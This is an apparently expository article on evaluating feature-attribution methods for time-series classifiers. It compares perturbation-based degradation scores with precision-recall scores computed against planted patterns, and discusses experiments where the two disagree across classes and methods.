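Scores can also differ between classes because the network needs more time points to recognise some classes than others. On FordA, Šimić and colleagues found higher scores for engines with a symptom than for engines without one. They attribute the gap to this difference, since the network recognised a symptom from fewer time points. DS is higher when the drop is faster, so it would still be higher for the symptom class if the replacement value were neutral.

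### What the penalty cannot tell you

A low $\mathrm{DS}_c$ can mean that the replacement favours one class, that the network spreads its evidence over more measurements for one class, or that the attribution is worse for one class. Only the last is a fault in the attribution, but the penalty is the same in all three cases.

The adjusted score also discards information. Class means of 1 and 0 give a $\mathrm{DS}_c$ of 0, and so do class means of 0 and 0. The first pair could come from an excellent attribution and a poor replacement value, and the second from a random ranking. Reporting the two class means separately avoids this loss and requires no extra computation, because computing the penalty already requires them.

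Changing the replacement value can help narrow down why scores differ between classes. Baer and colleagues suggest testing each series with several replacements that push predictions towards different classes. In the small model above, switching from 0 to 1 swaps the two class scores, which shows that the replacement produced the gap. If the same class stays low under every replacement, the test can't show whether the network or the attribution is responsible. Determining that requires data with a planted pattern, like the synthetic series that the same group used later in 2025.

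### Are altered inputs too unfamiliar?

A more general objection to perturbation scores is that the altered inputs are out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data. When the prediction drops, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be responding erratically to a strange input. This problem is separate from the class effect, since a flat stretch of zeros could be familiar from one class and still favour it, while an extremely large value could be unfamiliar and disrupt both classes equally. The objection also applies to attribution methods that mask the input, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it a critical flaw in those methods in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*.

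#### Retraining

One response is to make the altered inputs familiar to the network, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR replaces the top-ranked share of features in every input, trains a new network on the altered data and measures that network's accuracy. If accuracy falls, unfamiliarity can't be the reason, so the replaced features must have carried information that the remaining ones did not.

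This takes a lot of computation. Training has a random element, so Hooker and colleagues repeat it five times for each attribution method and each share of the input removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, a total of 120 training runs, and left out ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because of the computation required.

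More seriously, ROAR doesn't test the network you wanted to explain. Suppose features A and B carry the same evidence, and the original network uses only A. An attribution that ranks A first is correct, but once A is removed, the retrained network can use B and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues note that with fully redundant features, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. ROAR is therefore better at showing which features carry evidence in the data than which ones a particular model relies on. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) also looks beyond a single model, measuring how alterations affect a committee of independently trained classifiers. Šimić and colleagues add that someone choosing an attribution method for an existing model usually can't retrain it.

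Retraining also introduces its own bias. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), just smoothing one method's heatmaps made its ROAR result match those of two smoother methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR.

#### Better fillers

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a heatmap follows the outline of a bird and the test fills that area with a flat colour, the bird's silhouette is still visible. A network that saw only the masks recovered nearly as much information about the class as the altered pictures provided. The paper's alternative, ROAD, fills the area with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the edge of the mask hard to detect.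 It also doesn't need retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blurriness bias in ROAD as well.

A separate proposal by Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, cited in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), aims to make benchmarks consistent by decoupling the pixel-flipping test from the way it hides pixels. DS already partly does this through its LeRF curve, but comparing the two curves doesn't help when the replacement supports the class, because both curves then stay flat.

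#### Realistic replacements

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a series into meaningful regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and replaces a missing region with a generated one that fits its surroundings. It uses these replacements both to compute attributions and to score them, and also scores every method with a neutral, unrealistic filler. Its score is the rank correlation between the regions' attributed importance and the model's response to removing each one, so it isn't comparable with DS.

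| Method | Synthetic, realistic | Synthetic, neutral | FordA, realistic | FordA, neutral | Heartbeats, realistic | Heartbeats, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

On the synthetic series, changing the replacement completely reversed the ranking. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test" because a method that fills gaps in a certain way does best on a test that fills them the same way. They say the disagreement disappears on heartbeat recordings, where GRAIL stayed well ahead under realistic replacement and was close to its two nearest competitors under the neutral filler. But the ranking also reversed in their results for FordA, another real dataset, although those results come from only 24 recordings.

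GRAIL's lead under realistic replacement is weak evidence that its attributions are better, because GRAIL's own generator supplies the replacements. Menadjiev and colleagues also found that the generator's uncertainty estimates are inaccurate on the datasets where GRAIL's attributions score highest. Feature Occlusion, a simpler method, did well in the comparisons by Baer and colleagues and by Šimić and colleagues, but some of that success may come from its similarity to the test, since it is also a form of perturbation.

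Šimić and colleagues doubt that realistic replacements would solve the problem. On one set of fetal heart recordings, their ResNet and Inception networks were both about 95% accurate, yet the most effective replacement was zero for Inception and a copy of the stretch to the left for ResNet. They conclude that a suitable replacement depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data. A generator trained only on the data would contain no information about what the network has learned. They haven't tested generators, so their doubt rests on results from simpler replacements.

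### Choosing a replacement

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, compared 16 replacements and seven attribution methods on the FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices datasets. They altered the top-ranked measurements until the predicted class changed, and counted the series for which it did. On FordA, with extremely low replacement values, the Gradients method changed the most predictions, 2,088 out of 3,601, compared with 2,049 for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. With zeros, Feature Occlusion changed the most. They advise using several replacements and combining the results.

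Baer and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that no more than 60% of predictions changed for most datasets. That fits FordA, where the best result was 58%, but KernelSHAP changed 95% of predictions on FordB and nearly all of them on ElectricDevices. The FordB result is less impressive because it took a great many alterations per series. Schlegel and Keim suspect that their network had learned a narrow range of values for one class and assigned everything else to the other. Almost any large alteration would then change predictions from the first class to the second, but not the reverse.

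Šimić and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 23 replacements, 12 attribution methods, five network architectures and five datasets. No replacement was best everywhere. For ResNet, the best was a straight line across the gap on FordA, the local mean on FordB, and the Laplace filter, which emphasises sudden changes, on Wafer. On FordA, the ranking of replacements also differed between the symptom and no-symptom classes. They recommend zero, the series mean and Laplace as defaults. The first two are identical when the series have mean zero, so in effect there are two defaults. They advise against smoothing filters, which remove noise but leave the main trend in place.

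Šimić and colleagues deliberately included two bad replacement values, one positive and one negative, each 100 times larger in magnitude than anything in the series. These usually scored near zero, as intended, but the negative one scored very well on Wafer. They think this is probably because Wafer is an anomaly-detection task. If the network treats any strange series as an anomaly, extreme values will easily overturn a "normal" prediction but hardly ever an "anomaly" prediction, and a high average would again hide a gap between classes.

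Schlegel and Keim call KernelSHAP the best performer, while Šimić and colleagues rank it near the bottom and discourage its use on raw time series. The two studies used different networks, settings and scoring methods. Schlegel and Keim counted changed predictions without a LeRF comparison, so a ranking could score highest by disrupting the network rather than by finding the evidence it uses. KernelSHAP's heatmaps in Šimić and colleagues' examples are very noisy, which would scatter the alterations across the series. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that altering isolated pixels in photographs lowers the prediction by more than the loss of their information explains. A similar effect in time series could explain the disagreement over KernelSHAP, though nobody has tested this on these datasets.

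Šimić and colleagues combine several replacements by ranking the attribution methods under each one and taking a weighted average of the ranks. The weight is the square of the highest score any method achieved with that replacement, so an unsuitable replacement has little effect on the result. In their example, the top score is 0.049 with random noise and 0.451 with the series mean, so the series mean counts about 85 times as much. They also checked the score on an untrained network, which had learned nothing for an attribution to find. No combination of method and replacement scored above 0.006, compared with 0.451 after training.

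Their weighting assumes that a replacement is trustworthy if some attribution method scores highly with it. Baer and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, because on FordA and FordB the replacements with the highest average scores also had the widest gaps between classes. The score used to set the weights includes a consistency measure, but it counts only how often the result is positive, so a class whose scores are all barely above zero would pass. Computing the weights separately for each class would expose the problem.

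## How does a ground-truth precision-recall score work?

Researchers compute a ground-truth score without altering the input, so they don't have to choose a replacement value. The score requires a record of where the class-separating pattern is. Real recordings rarely include this record, so researchers create data and insert the pattern themselves.

### Planting the pattern

In their 2025 synthetic experiments, Baer and colleagues made each series by adding two lists of 150 numbers:

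$$x = n + f$$

The list $n$ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation one. The list $f$ is zero everywhere except in the feature window, a run of consecutive steps that holds the pattern. They used four patterns, where $A$ is the strength, $L$ is the length of the window and $t$ counts steps from its start:

| Pattern | Value of $f$ inside the window |
|---|---|
| Level | $A$ |
| Pulse | $A\,e^{-(t-L/2)^2/2\sigma^2}$, with $\sigma = L/6$ |
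| Sine | $A\sin(2\pi t/10)$ |
| Trend | $At/(L-1)$ |

Both classes in a dataset contain the same kind of pattern. In four datasets, the pattern differs in strength between classes, with $A=1$ for class 0 and $A=2$ for class 1, and every window lasts 60 steps. In the other four, the strength is always 2, but the window lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. The window starts at a random place in each series, so a network can't use its position to identify the class.

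The correct answer is a third list, the ground-truth mask, which has a 1 for each step inside the window and a 0 for each step outside. The program that plants the pattern can also generate the mask, so nobody has to label the steps by hand. The mask gives every step in the window equal weight, even where the pattern is close to zero. For example, a trend starts at zero, and a pulse is only about 1% of its full height at the edge of its window.

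### Treating the attribution as a search result

You can judge a search engine by how many relevant documents it puts near the top. Here the documents are time steps, and the relevant ones are those in the feature window. Pick a threshold and mark every step whose attribution is at least that high. Let $TP$ be the number of marked steps inside the window, $FP$ the number of marked steps outside it, and $P$ the length of the window. Then

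$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{P}$$

Precision is the share of marked steps that lie in the window, and recall is the share of the window that you have marked. As the threshold falls, recall rises or stays the same, while precision can rise or fall.

Take a series of ten steps with the pattern in steps 4 to 7, and suppose the attributions for steps 1 to 10 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.90, 0.70, 0.20, 0.60, 0.15, 0.80 and 0. Lowering the threshold adds one step at a time:

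| Steps marked | Step added | In the window? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 9 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 7 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 6 | yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The last four steps are all outside the window, so recall stays at 1 while precision falls to 0.40.

The AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a software package that calculates this area. In the package's code (xaitimesynth, *Metrics*), the curve starts at precision 1, keeps the highest precision reached at each level of recall, and joins the points with straight lines. The area is 0.81 in the example, and it would be 1 if the ranking put all four window steps first.

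### Why prevalence matters

A score of 0.81 is less impressive when compared with a random ranking, which has a precision of 0.4 on average in the example. A random selection of steps tends to contain the same proportion of window steps as the whole series, so its expected precision equals the prevalence. The same is true of ordinary classifiers. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives a random baseline of 0.5 when the two classes are the same size and 0.09 when negatives outnumber positives ten to one.

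When the window lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1, the baselines are 0.2 and 0.4. Class 1 would then have the higher AUC-PR even if every attribution were random. Baer and colleagues correct for this with a normalised score:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \text{prevalence}}{1 - \text{prevalence}}$$

This makes a random ranking 0 and a perfect one 1, whatever the length of the window. The same raw area can then mean quite different things:

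| Raw AUC-PR | Normalised, 20% window | Normalised, 40% window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ten-step example scores 0.69. The division is necessary because subtracting the baseline alone would give a perfect attribution 0.8 for the short window and 0.6 for the long one.

Normalising sets only the two ends of the scale, so window length still affects the scores in between. An attribution that finds 30 steps of the pattern has found all of a 30-step window but half of a 60-step one. Random rankings also score slightly above zero on average, because the package starts the curve at precision 1 and keeps the highest precision at each recall. For a ranking of 150 steps, the average is about 0.05 with a 30-step window and 0.04 with a 60-step one. This offset is too small to matter for most comparisons, but a score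 of 0.04 is no evidence that an attribution found any of the pattern.

### Ties and the rule for joining points

The area also depends on how you join the points. In the ten-step example, joining them in a staircase gives 0.77 instead of 0.81. Straight lines give 0.73 if you keep every point, including the lower-precision point when two share the same recall.

Ties can make a much bigger difference. Suppose an attribution gives ten steps of a 60-step window different positive values and the other 140 steps, inside and outside the window, exactly zero. No threshold can separate the zeros, so the curve jumps from precision 1 at recall 0.17 to precision 0.4 at recall 1. Joining those two points with a straight line gives a normalised score of 0.58, while a staircase gives 0.17. Putting the tied steps in random order gives about 0.30 on average. The straight line gives too high a score because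 precision falls gradually along it, whereas under random ordering precision drops quickly once the tied steps begin.

*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in biology. Ten popular tools gave six different areas under the precision-recall curve for one classifier, ranging from 0.416 to 0.684. Joining the points on the curve with straight lines generally gave the highest values, and joining them with a staircase gave the lowest. *VUS* (2025), which evaluates methods for finding anomalies in time series, uses the staircase for this reason.

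Baer and colleagues used straight lines. This should matter little for Gradients, which rarely gives two steps the same value. It could matter more for Feature Occlusion, which can give a run of steps the same value if it hides them together.

### Other localization scores

AUC-PR is one of several scores for localization, the agreement between an attribution's top positions and the mask. These scores differ mainly in how much of the window the top positions must cover.

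The ROC area is the probability that a randomly chosen step inside the window ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A random ranking scores 0.5 at any prevalence, so the score doesn't need to be corrected for a changing baseline. But when the window is short, the ROC area is less sensitive than AUC-PR to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced two simpler scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask:

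$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{window}} r_i}{\sum_{i} r_i}$$

Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked steps that lie inside the window, where K is the number of steps in the window. The pointing game, which comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), checks only whether the highest-ranked position is inside.

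Two attributions for the earlier series of 150 steps, which has a pattern in steps 41 to 100 and a noise spike at step 120, show how the scores differ. The narrow attribution puts nearly all its weight on steps 41 to 50 and ranks the rest at random. The broad attribution gives the sixty pattern steps slightly different weights, all close to 1, but gives the spike a weight of 2 and the remaining steps almost no weight.

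| Score | Narrow | Broad, with a false spike |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| ROC area | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Normalised AUC-PR | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The pointing game and mass accuracy can give a perfect score to an attribution that highlights only a few points inside the mask. Rank accuracy, the ROC area and AUC-PR are perfect only when every position in the mask ranks above every position outside it. Mass accuracy therefore requires only the "major" part of the attribution to lie on the right object, as Arras and colleagues say, but they also say this of rank accuracy, for which it is not true.

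Negative attributions can also distort these scores. Arras and colleagues made all values positive before scoring, but the formula in xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions* divides by the signed sum. An attribution with a total of 3 inside the window and −1 outside would therefore get a mass accuracy of 1.5, when the maximum is supposed to be 1. For AUC-PR, a step in the window with a strongly negative attribution goes to the bottom of the ranking and counts as a miss, even though its attribution indicates a large effect.

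### How the practice developed

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) planted patterns in 70 time-series datasets. Each series had 50 channels and 50 time steps. They added 1 to a block of values in one class and subtracted 1 from the block in the other. They combined ten arrangements of the block with seven kinds of background to make the 70 datasets.

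They then combined the two kinds of scores. They replaced the top-ranked values with new samples from the background process, which they knew because they had written it, and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. At each stage they also calculated the precision and recall of the replaced values. Attribution methods usually found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every channel at those steps.

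The methods that caused the steepest falls in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall didn't mean that a method had found the planted block. For one network and dataset, replacing the values chosen by SmoothGrad lowered accuracy slightly more than replacing those chosen by DeepSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, but SmoothGrad had the smaller area under the precision-recall curve (0.294 against 0.344). A follow-up, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), reported precision and recall as differences from a random baseline, because that baseline can vary between models.

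CLEVR-XAI did something similar for images. Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes, each with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and a network answered questions about them. The mask for "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" covers the sphere. Changing the question changes the mask, so an attribution method can't do well just by highlighting whatever stands out.

On about 40,000 simple questions, layer-wise relevance propagation had a mean mass accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for Integrated Gradients and 0.49 for Gradients. The ranking deserves some caution because Samek had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, and the team tuned every method on the same masks they used for scoring. The tuning also showed that Integrated Gradients scored only 0.27 with a black image as its baseline, so researchers could use the masks to detect a bad baseline,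 which they can't do with axioms alone.

*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2023) makes two objections to the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues. First, adding a constant changes the average of a series, so a network could succeed without learning anything about how values change over time. Second, scoring against the block assumes that the network uses all of the planted information and nothing else.

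Turbé and colleagues' own dataset has six channels of 500 steps. Two randomly chosen channels each contain a 100-step burst of a sine wave, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60. The network usually has to read both bursts and combine them. Turbé and colleagues knew where every burst was, but they used perturbation scores instead of measuring how well the attributions overlapped with the bursts. They trained their networks on series with up to 80% of the values replaced by noise, so that the networks would already have seen inputs like the altered ones.

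Recent papers tend to use precision-recall when the data have ground truth and a perturbation score when they don't. *AnchorMoE* (2026) reports AUC-PR on planted patterns. On real data, it retrains a network on only the top-ranked 20% of time steps and measures its accuracy. It calls both results faithfulness. *TimeSliver* (2026) also uses AUC-PR on synthetic series and retraining on real ones.

Until 2026, each research group wrote its own code for planting patterns. In March 2026, Baer, who led the class-dependence studies, released xaitimesynth as a shared tool to replace that code. You choose a background, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle, and a pattern for each class. The package generates the series and records the masks, then scores any attributions you give it with AUC-PR and seven other measures. Baer compared it with seven existing packages and found none that both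 generated time series and scored localization. Because xaitimesynth doesn't compute attributions or perturbation scores, you still need other software to compare the two kinds of score directly.

### What the score estimates

A localization score estimates how much an attribution overlaps with the mask, which marks where the dataset's designer put the class difference. The formula doesn't include the model, so you could draw an attribution by hand, without training a network, and it would get a perfect score if it matched the mask.

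To treat the score as evidence about a model, you have to assume that an accurate model must be using the planted feature. Baer makes a cautious version of this assumption, that an accurate model probably relies on the planted pattern if nothing else separates the classes. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the stronger assumption that the model uses "all and only" the designed features, and point out that nothing guarantees it.

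The "all" and "only" parts of the claim require different evidence. If the data contain no other clue to the class, high accuracy is good evidence that the model uses something in the window, though even careful designs can leave unintended clues outside it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) deals with other clues by reassigning labels. In its example, the new labels match the medical features in X-ray images too poorly for a model to succeed without using an added watermark.

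High accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model uses all of the window. If it uses only ten of the sixty pattern steps, a correct attribution can get a perfect score on the pointing game and mass accuracy, but not on AUC-PR. Arras and colleagues tried to check their masks with questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. Their three best methods scored at most 0.02 higher on those questions than on all simple questions, which suggests that the network used the right object for simple questions of all kinds. However, the check relies on the attribution methods that the masks are meant to test, and it can't show that the network used the object's whole surface.

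Baer and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 scores assume a good attribution covers the entire window, and that a model may instead rely on a few points, such as the steps where a level changes.

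## What happened when both scores were applied to the same attributions?

Baer and colleagues calculated both a normalised AUC-PR and a degradation score (DS) for every attribution in their 2025 synthetic experiments. In most datasets, the class with the higher AUC-PR had the lower DS. For individual series, the two scores were only weakly correlated.

### The experiment

Each of the four patterns appears in two datasets, one where the classes differ in the pattern's strength (Amplitude-Sine, for example) and one where they differ in its length (Length-Sine). Class 1 always has the stronger or longer pattern.

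Baer and colleagues trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset and tested them on 300 series. They explained the predictions with Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion, producing 14,400 attributions. Each attribution got one normalised AUC-PR and two degradation scores, one using zeros as replacement values and the other using Gaussian noise.

Each perturbation run altered as many measurements as the feature window was long. This was 60 for both classes in the amplitude datasets, but 30 for class 0 and 60 for class 1 in the length datasets. If an attribution ranks the measurements in the window above all others, the run ends just as the last of the pattern disappears.

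DS depends on the length of the run, so the unequal runs make the length datasets harder to interpret. Suppose a network relies equally on ten measurements and ignores the rest, and the attribution ranks those ten first. Altering one measurement at a time gives a DS of 0.85 after 30 alterations and 0.925 after 60, even though the attribution is perfect both times. If the network relies equally on every measurement in the window, the scores are 0.52 and 0.51. Neither case gives class 0 much of an advantage, so the unequal runs probably don't explain why class 0 usually scored higher on DS. The amplitude datasets don't have this problem.

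### Which class scored higher?

Averaging the published normalised AUC-PR values over both networks and all three attribution methods gives:

| Dataset | ResNet accuracy | InceptionTime accuracy | AUC-PR, class 0 | AUC-PR, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude-Level | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Amplitude-Pulse | 90.0% | 72.3% | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Amplitude-Sine | 99.7% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.53 |
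| Amplitude-Trend | 92.0% | 94.0% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Length-Level | 100% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Length-Pulse | 92.3% | 94.7% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Length-Sine | 99.7% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Length-Trend | 92.7% | 97.3% | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Class 1 scored higher on localization in seven of the eight datasets, all except Length-Level, but class 0 scored higher on DS in six of the eight. The two scores would therefore usually lead to opposite conclusions about which class the methods explain better.

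Eight datasets are too few for these counts to be strong evidence, since six or more of eight coin tosses land the same way 29% of the time. The size of some gaps is more convincing. For ResNet on Amplitude-Sine, Integrated Gradients had an average DS of 0.778 on class 0 and −0.067 on class 1 when the replacement value was zero. With about 150 test series per class and scores between −1 and 1, the standard error of each average is at most 0.08. Random variation in which series were tested can't explain a gap that large.

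Baer and colleagues also noticed that the datasets with the highest scores for one class had the sharpest disagreements about which class did better. This is partly arithmetic, since two low averages can't be far apart unless one is negative. Still, it means a high score on either measure doesn't indicate that the other will agree.

High localization scores didn't coincide with accurate classifiers either. The highest average in the detailed results, 0.750, came from Gradients on class 1 of Amplitude-Pulse, where the InceptionTime network was only 72.3% accurate and had an F1 score of 0.70, which combines the precision and recall of its predictions. That dataset deserves less weight in any count. The averages group series by true class, so if the attributions explained the predicted class, as they usually do, 83 of the 300 series were explained for the wrong class.

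### The level datasets

Both networks classified every series in the Length-Level dataset correctly, yet its localization scores were the lowest of any dataset. Poor classification therefore can't explain the low scores.

Baer and colleagues suggest that the attributions concentrate on the change points, where the level jumps up or drops back. That would lower AUC-PR and also limit the effect of altering individual steps inside the window, which could explain why DS was low as well.

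The suggestion is plausible, particularly for Length-Level. The raised level has the same height in both classes, so no single time step inside the window identifies the class. The network has to determine how long the level lasts, and the distance between the two jumps would be enough for that.

But change points can't explain all of the low scores. An attribution that highlights the jumps and ranks everything else at random should still score above zero. Feature Occlusion averaged −0.183 for InceptionTime on class 1 of Length-Level. The lowest possible score for a 60-step window is about −0.27, so much of the window must have ranked below the noise outside it. Measurements in the middle of the window may have received strongly negative attributions, which a signed ranking puts at the bottom.

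A low average can also result from large scores of opposite sign. For ResNet on class 1 of Amplitude-Level, with zeros as the replacement, Gradients had a DS of −0.430 and Integrated Gradients had 0.508. These nearly cancel when averaged, although the first ranking looks much worse than random and the second much better.

### Most of the reversal comes from ResNet

The headline counts combine the two architectures, which behaved differently. On Amplitude-Sine, the average DS over all three methods and both replacement values was:

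| Network | DS, class 0 | DS, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| InceptionTime | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Both together | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The combined average is higher for class 0 only because ResNet's gap is so large. With InceptionTime, class 1 scored higher on both DS and AUC-PR, so the two measures agreed.

On Amplitude-Pulse and all four sine and trend datasets, ResNet had a higher AUC-PR for class 1 but a higher DS for class 0. This pattern appeared with more than one attribution method. For Integrated Gradients and Feature Occlusion on the pulse, sine and trend datasets with an amplitude contrast, class 0 had the higher DS in all 12 comparisons, counting both replacement values. Class 1 had the higher AUC-PR in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth.

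For InceptionTime, the next table leaves out the two level datasets, where scores were low, and Amplitude-Pulse, where the network was inaccurate. Each pair of numbers gives class 0 first and class 1 second, averaged over the three attribution methods:

| Dataset | AUC-PR | DS, Gaussian noise | DS, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude-Sine | 0.20, 0.63 | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.44, 0.43 |
| Amplitude-Trend | 0.34, 0.49 | 0.21, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.59 |
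| Length-Pulse | 0.25, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.31 | 0.09, 0.53 |
| Length-Sine | 0.35, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.38 | 0.32, 0.30 |
| Length-Trend | 0.22, 0.29 | 0.21, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.22 |

Class 1 did better than class 0 on both scores in 23 of the 30 comparisons, counting each method and replacement value separately. If you average the scores over the two replacement values, class 1 did better on both in four of the five datasets. The exception was Length-Trend, where class 0 had a slightly higher DS (0.16, against 0.14 for class 1).

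DS and AUC-PR favoured opposite classes on all four sine and trend datasets with ResNet, but on only one of them with InceptionTime. The general statement that the two scores favour opposite classes is therefore too broad.

One difference between the architectures is how much of the series they can take in at once. *InceptionTime* (2019), the paper that introduced the second architecture, describes filters up to 40 steps long, almost ten times as long as ResNet's. It calculates the receptive field, the stretch of input that can affect one output of the last filtering layer, as

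$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}(k_i - 1)$$

where $d$ is the number of layers and $k_i$ is the filter length in layer $i$. Six layers of 40-step filters give 235 steps, more than the whole 150-step series. InceptionTime could therefore respond to an entire pattern where ResNet responds to shorter pieces of it, but the published scores can't show whether it did.

### Do the scores rank attribution methods the same way?

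Most people who compute these scores want to choose an attribution method rather than compare classes, and the two comparisons are separate. If a replacement value adds 0.3 to the DS of every class 0 attribution, the order of the class averages may reverse, but the ranking of methods within each class stays the same. Two scores can also rank the classes the same way while ranking every method differently.

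ResNet's results on Amplitude-Sine contain both agreement and disagreement about methods. With zeros as the replacement, they were:

| Method | AUC-PR, class 0 | DS, class 0 | AUC-PR, class 1 | DS, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.219 | 0.511 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.778 | 0.262 | −0.067 |
| Feature Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.561 | 0.681 | 0.231 |

For class 0, Integrated Gradients is the worst method on AUC-PR and the best on DS, so someone choosing a method by DS would pick the one that located the sine wave least well. The order is not completely reversed, because Feature Occlusion beats Gradients on both measures. For class 1, both measures rank Feature Occlusion first, Gradients second and Integrated Gradients third. Perturbing with Gaussian noise instead of zeros gives the same DS order for both classes.

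For ResNet on class 1 of Amplitude-Pulse, the order on AUC-PR was Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Feature Occlusion, and the order on DS was the reverse with either replacement value. The AUC-PR averages were close together, from 0.270 to 0.313, so this reversal is less impressive than it first appears. The DS averages with zeros as the replacement value were further apart, from −0.220 to 0.086.

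The two scores conflicted most consistently for Gradients. For class 1 series and ResNet, the method's AUC-PR was above zero in all eight datasets and averaged 0.29, so its rankings located the pattern better than chance. Its DS was below zero in seven of the eight with both replacement values, which is usually read as worse than random. Negative scores for Gradients are not surprising, because the sign of a slope isn't enough to predict the effect of replacing a measurement. But someone relying on DS would reject attributions that contained information about the pattern's location.

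With InceptionTime, the two scores could agree about classes and still disagree about methods. Across the five datasets listed for that network, each with two classes, AUC-PR and DS ranked the same method best in five of ten cases, with either replacement value. Picking at random from three methods would produce a match in about three of ten cases, so the agreement is little better than chance.

#### The correlations

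Baer and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw values. A correlation of 1 means two scores give the same order, −1 means they give opposite orders, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. The researchers calculated a correlation for each series and then averaged these by dataset and class.

No dataset had strong agreement between the two scores for either class. The averages ranged from −0.18 for class 0 of Amplitude-Sine to 0.291 for class 1 of Length-Sine. The other class in each of these datasets had a quite different average, 0.112 for class 1 of Amplitude-Sine and slightly below zero for class 0 of Length-Sine.

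The class gaps can't have produced these low correlations. Each correlation is for a single series, which belongs to one class, so raising DS equally for every class 0 attribution would leave that correlation unchanged. The low values are therefore separate evidence that the two scores rank attributions differently.

The correlations are also imprecise. Three methods, two networks and two replacement values give at most twelve pairs of scores per series. With only three methods to rank, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. An average near zero could mean that the scores are unrelated for almost every series, or that they agree strongly for half the series and disagree strongly for the rest. You can't tell which from the average, and the second case might be useful because you could look for what separates the two groups.

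A correlation that pools both networks depends partly on whether the scores agree that attributions for ResNet are better than attributions for InceptionTime, which doesn't help someone choosing a method for a model they already have. Testing three attribution methods is enough to show that DS and AUC-PR sometimes rank different methods first, but not to estimate how often that would happen among the dozens of methods in use.

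### One trained network per setting

Baer and colleagues report a single accuracy for each architecture and dataset, without confidence intervals or repeated trainings, so they appear to have trained each network once. Averages over three hundred test series are fairly precise for those networks, but another network trained on the same data might have different class gaps.

There is good reason to expect some variation. *InceptionTime* found that the accuracy of a single Inception network varied widely between trainings, as ResNet's does, because the initial weights and part of the training process are random. The original InceptionTime therefore averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. Using more than five brought no significant improvement.

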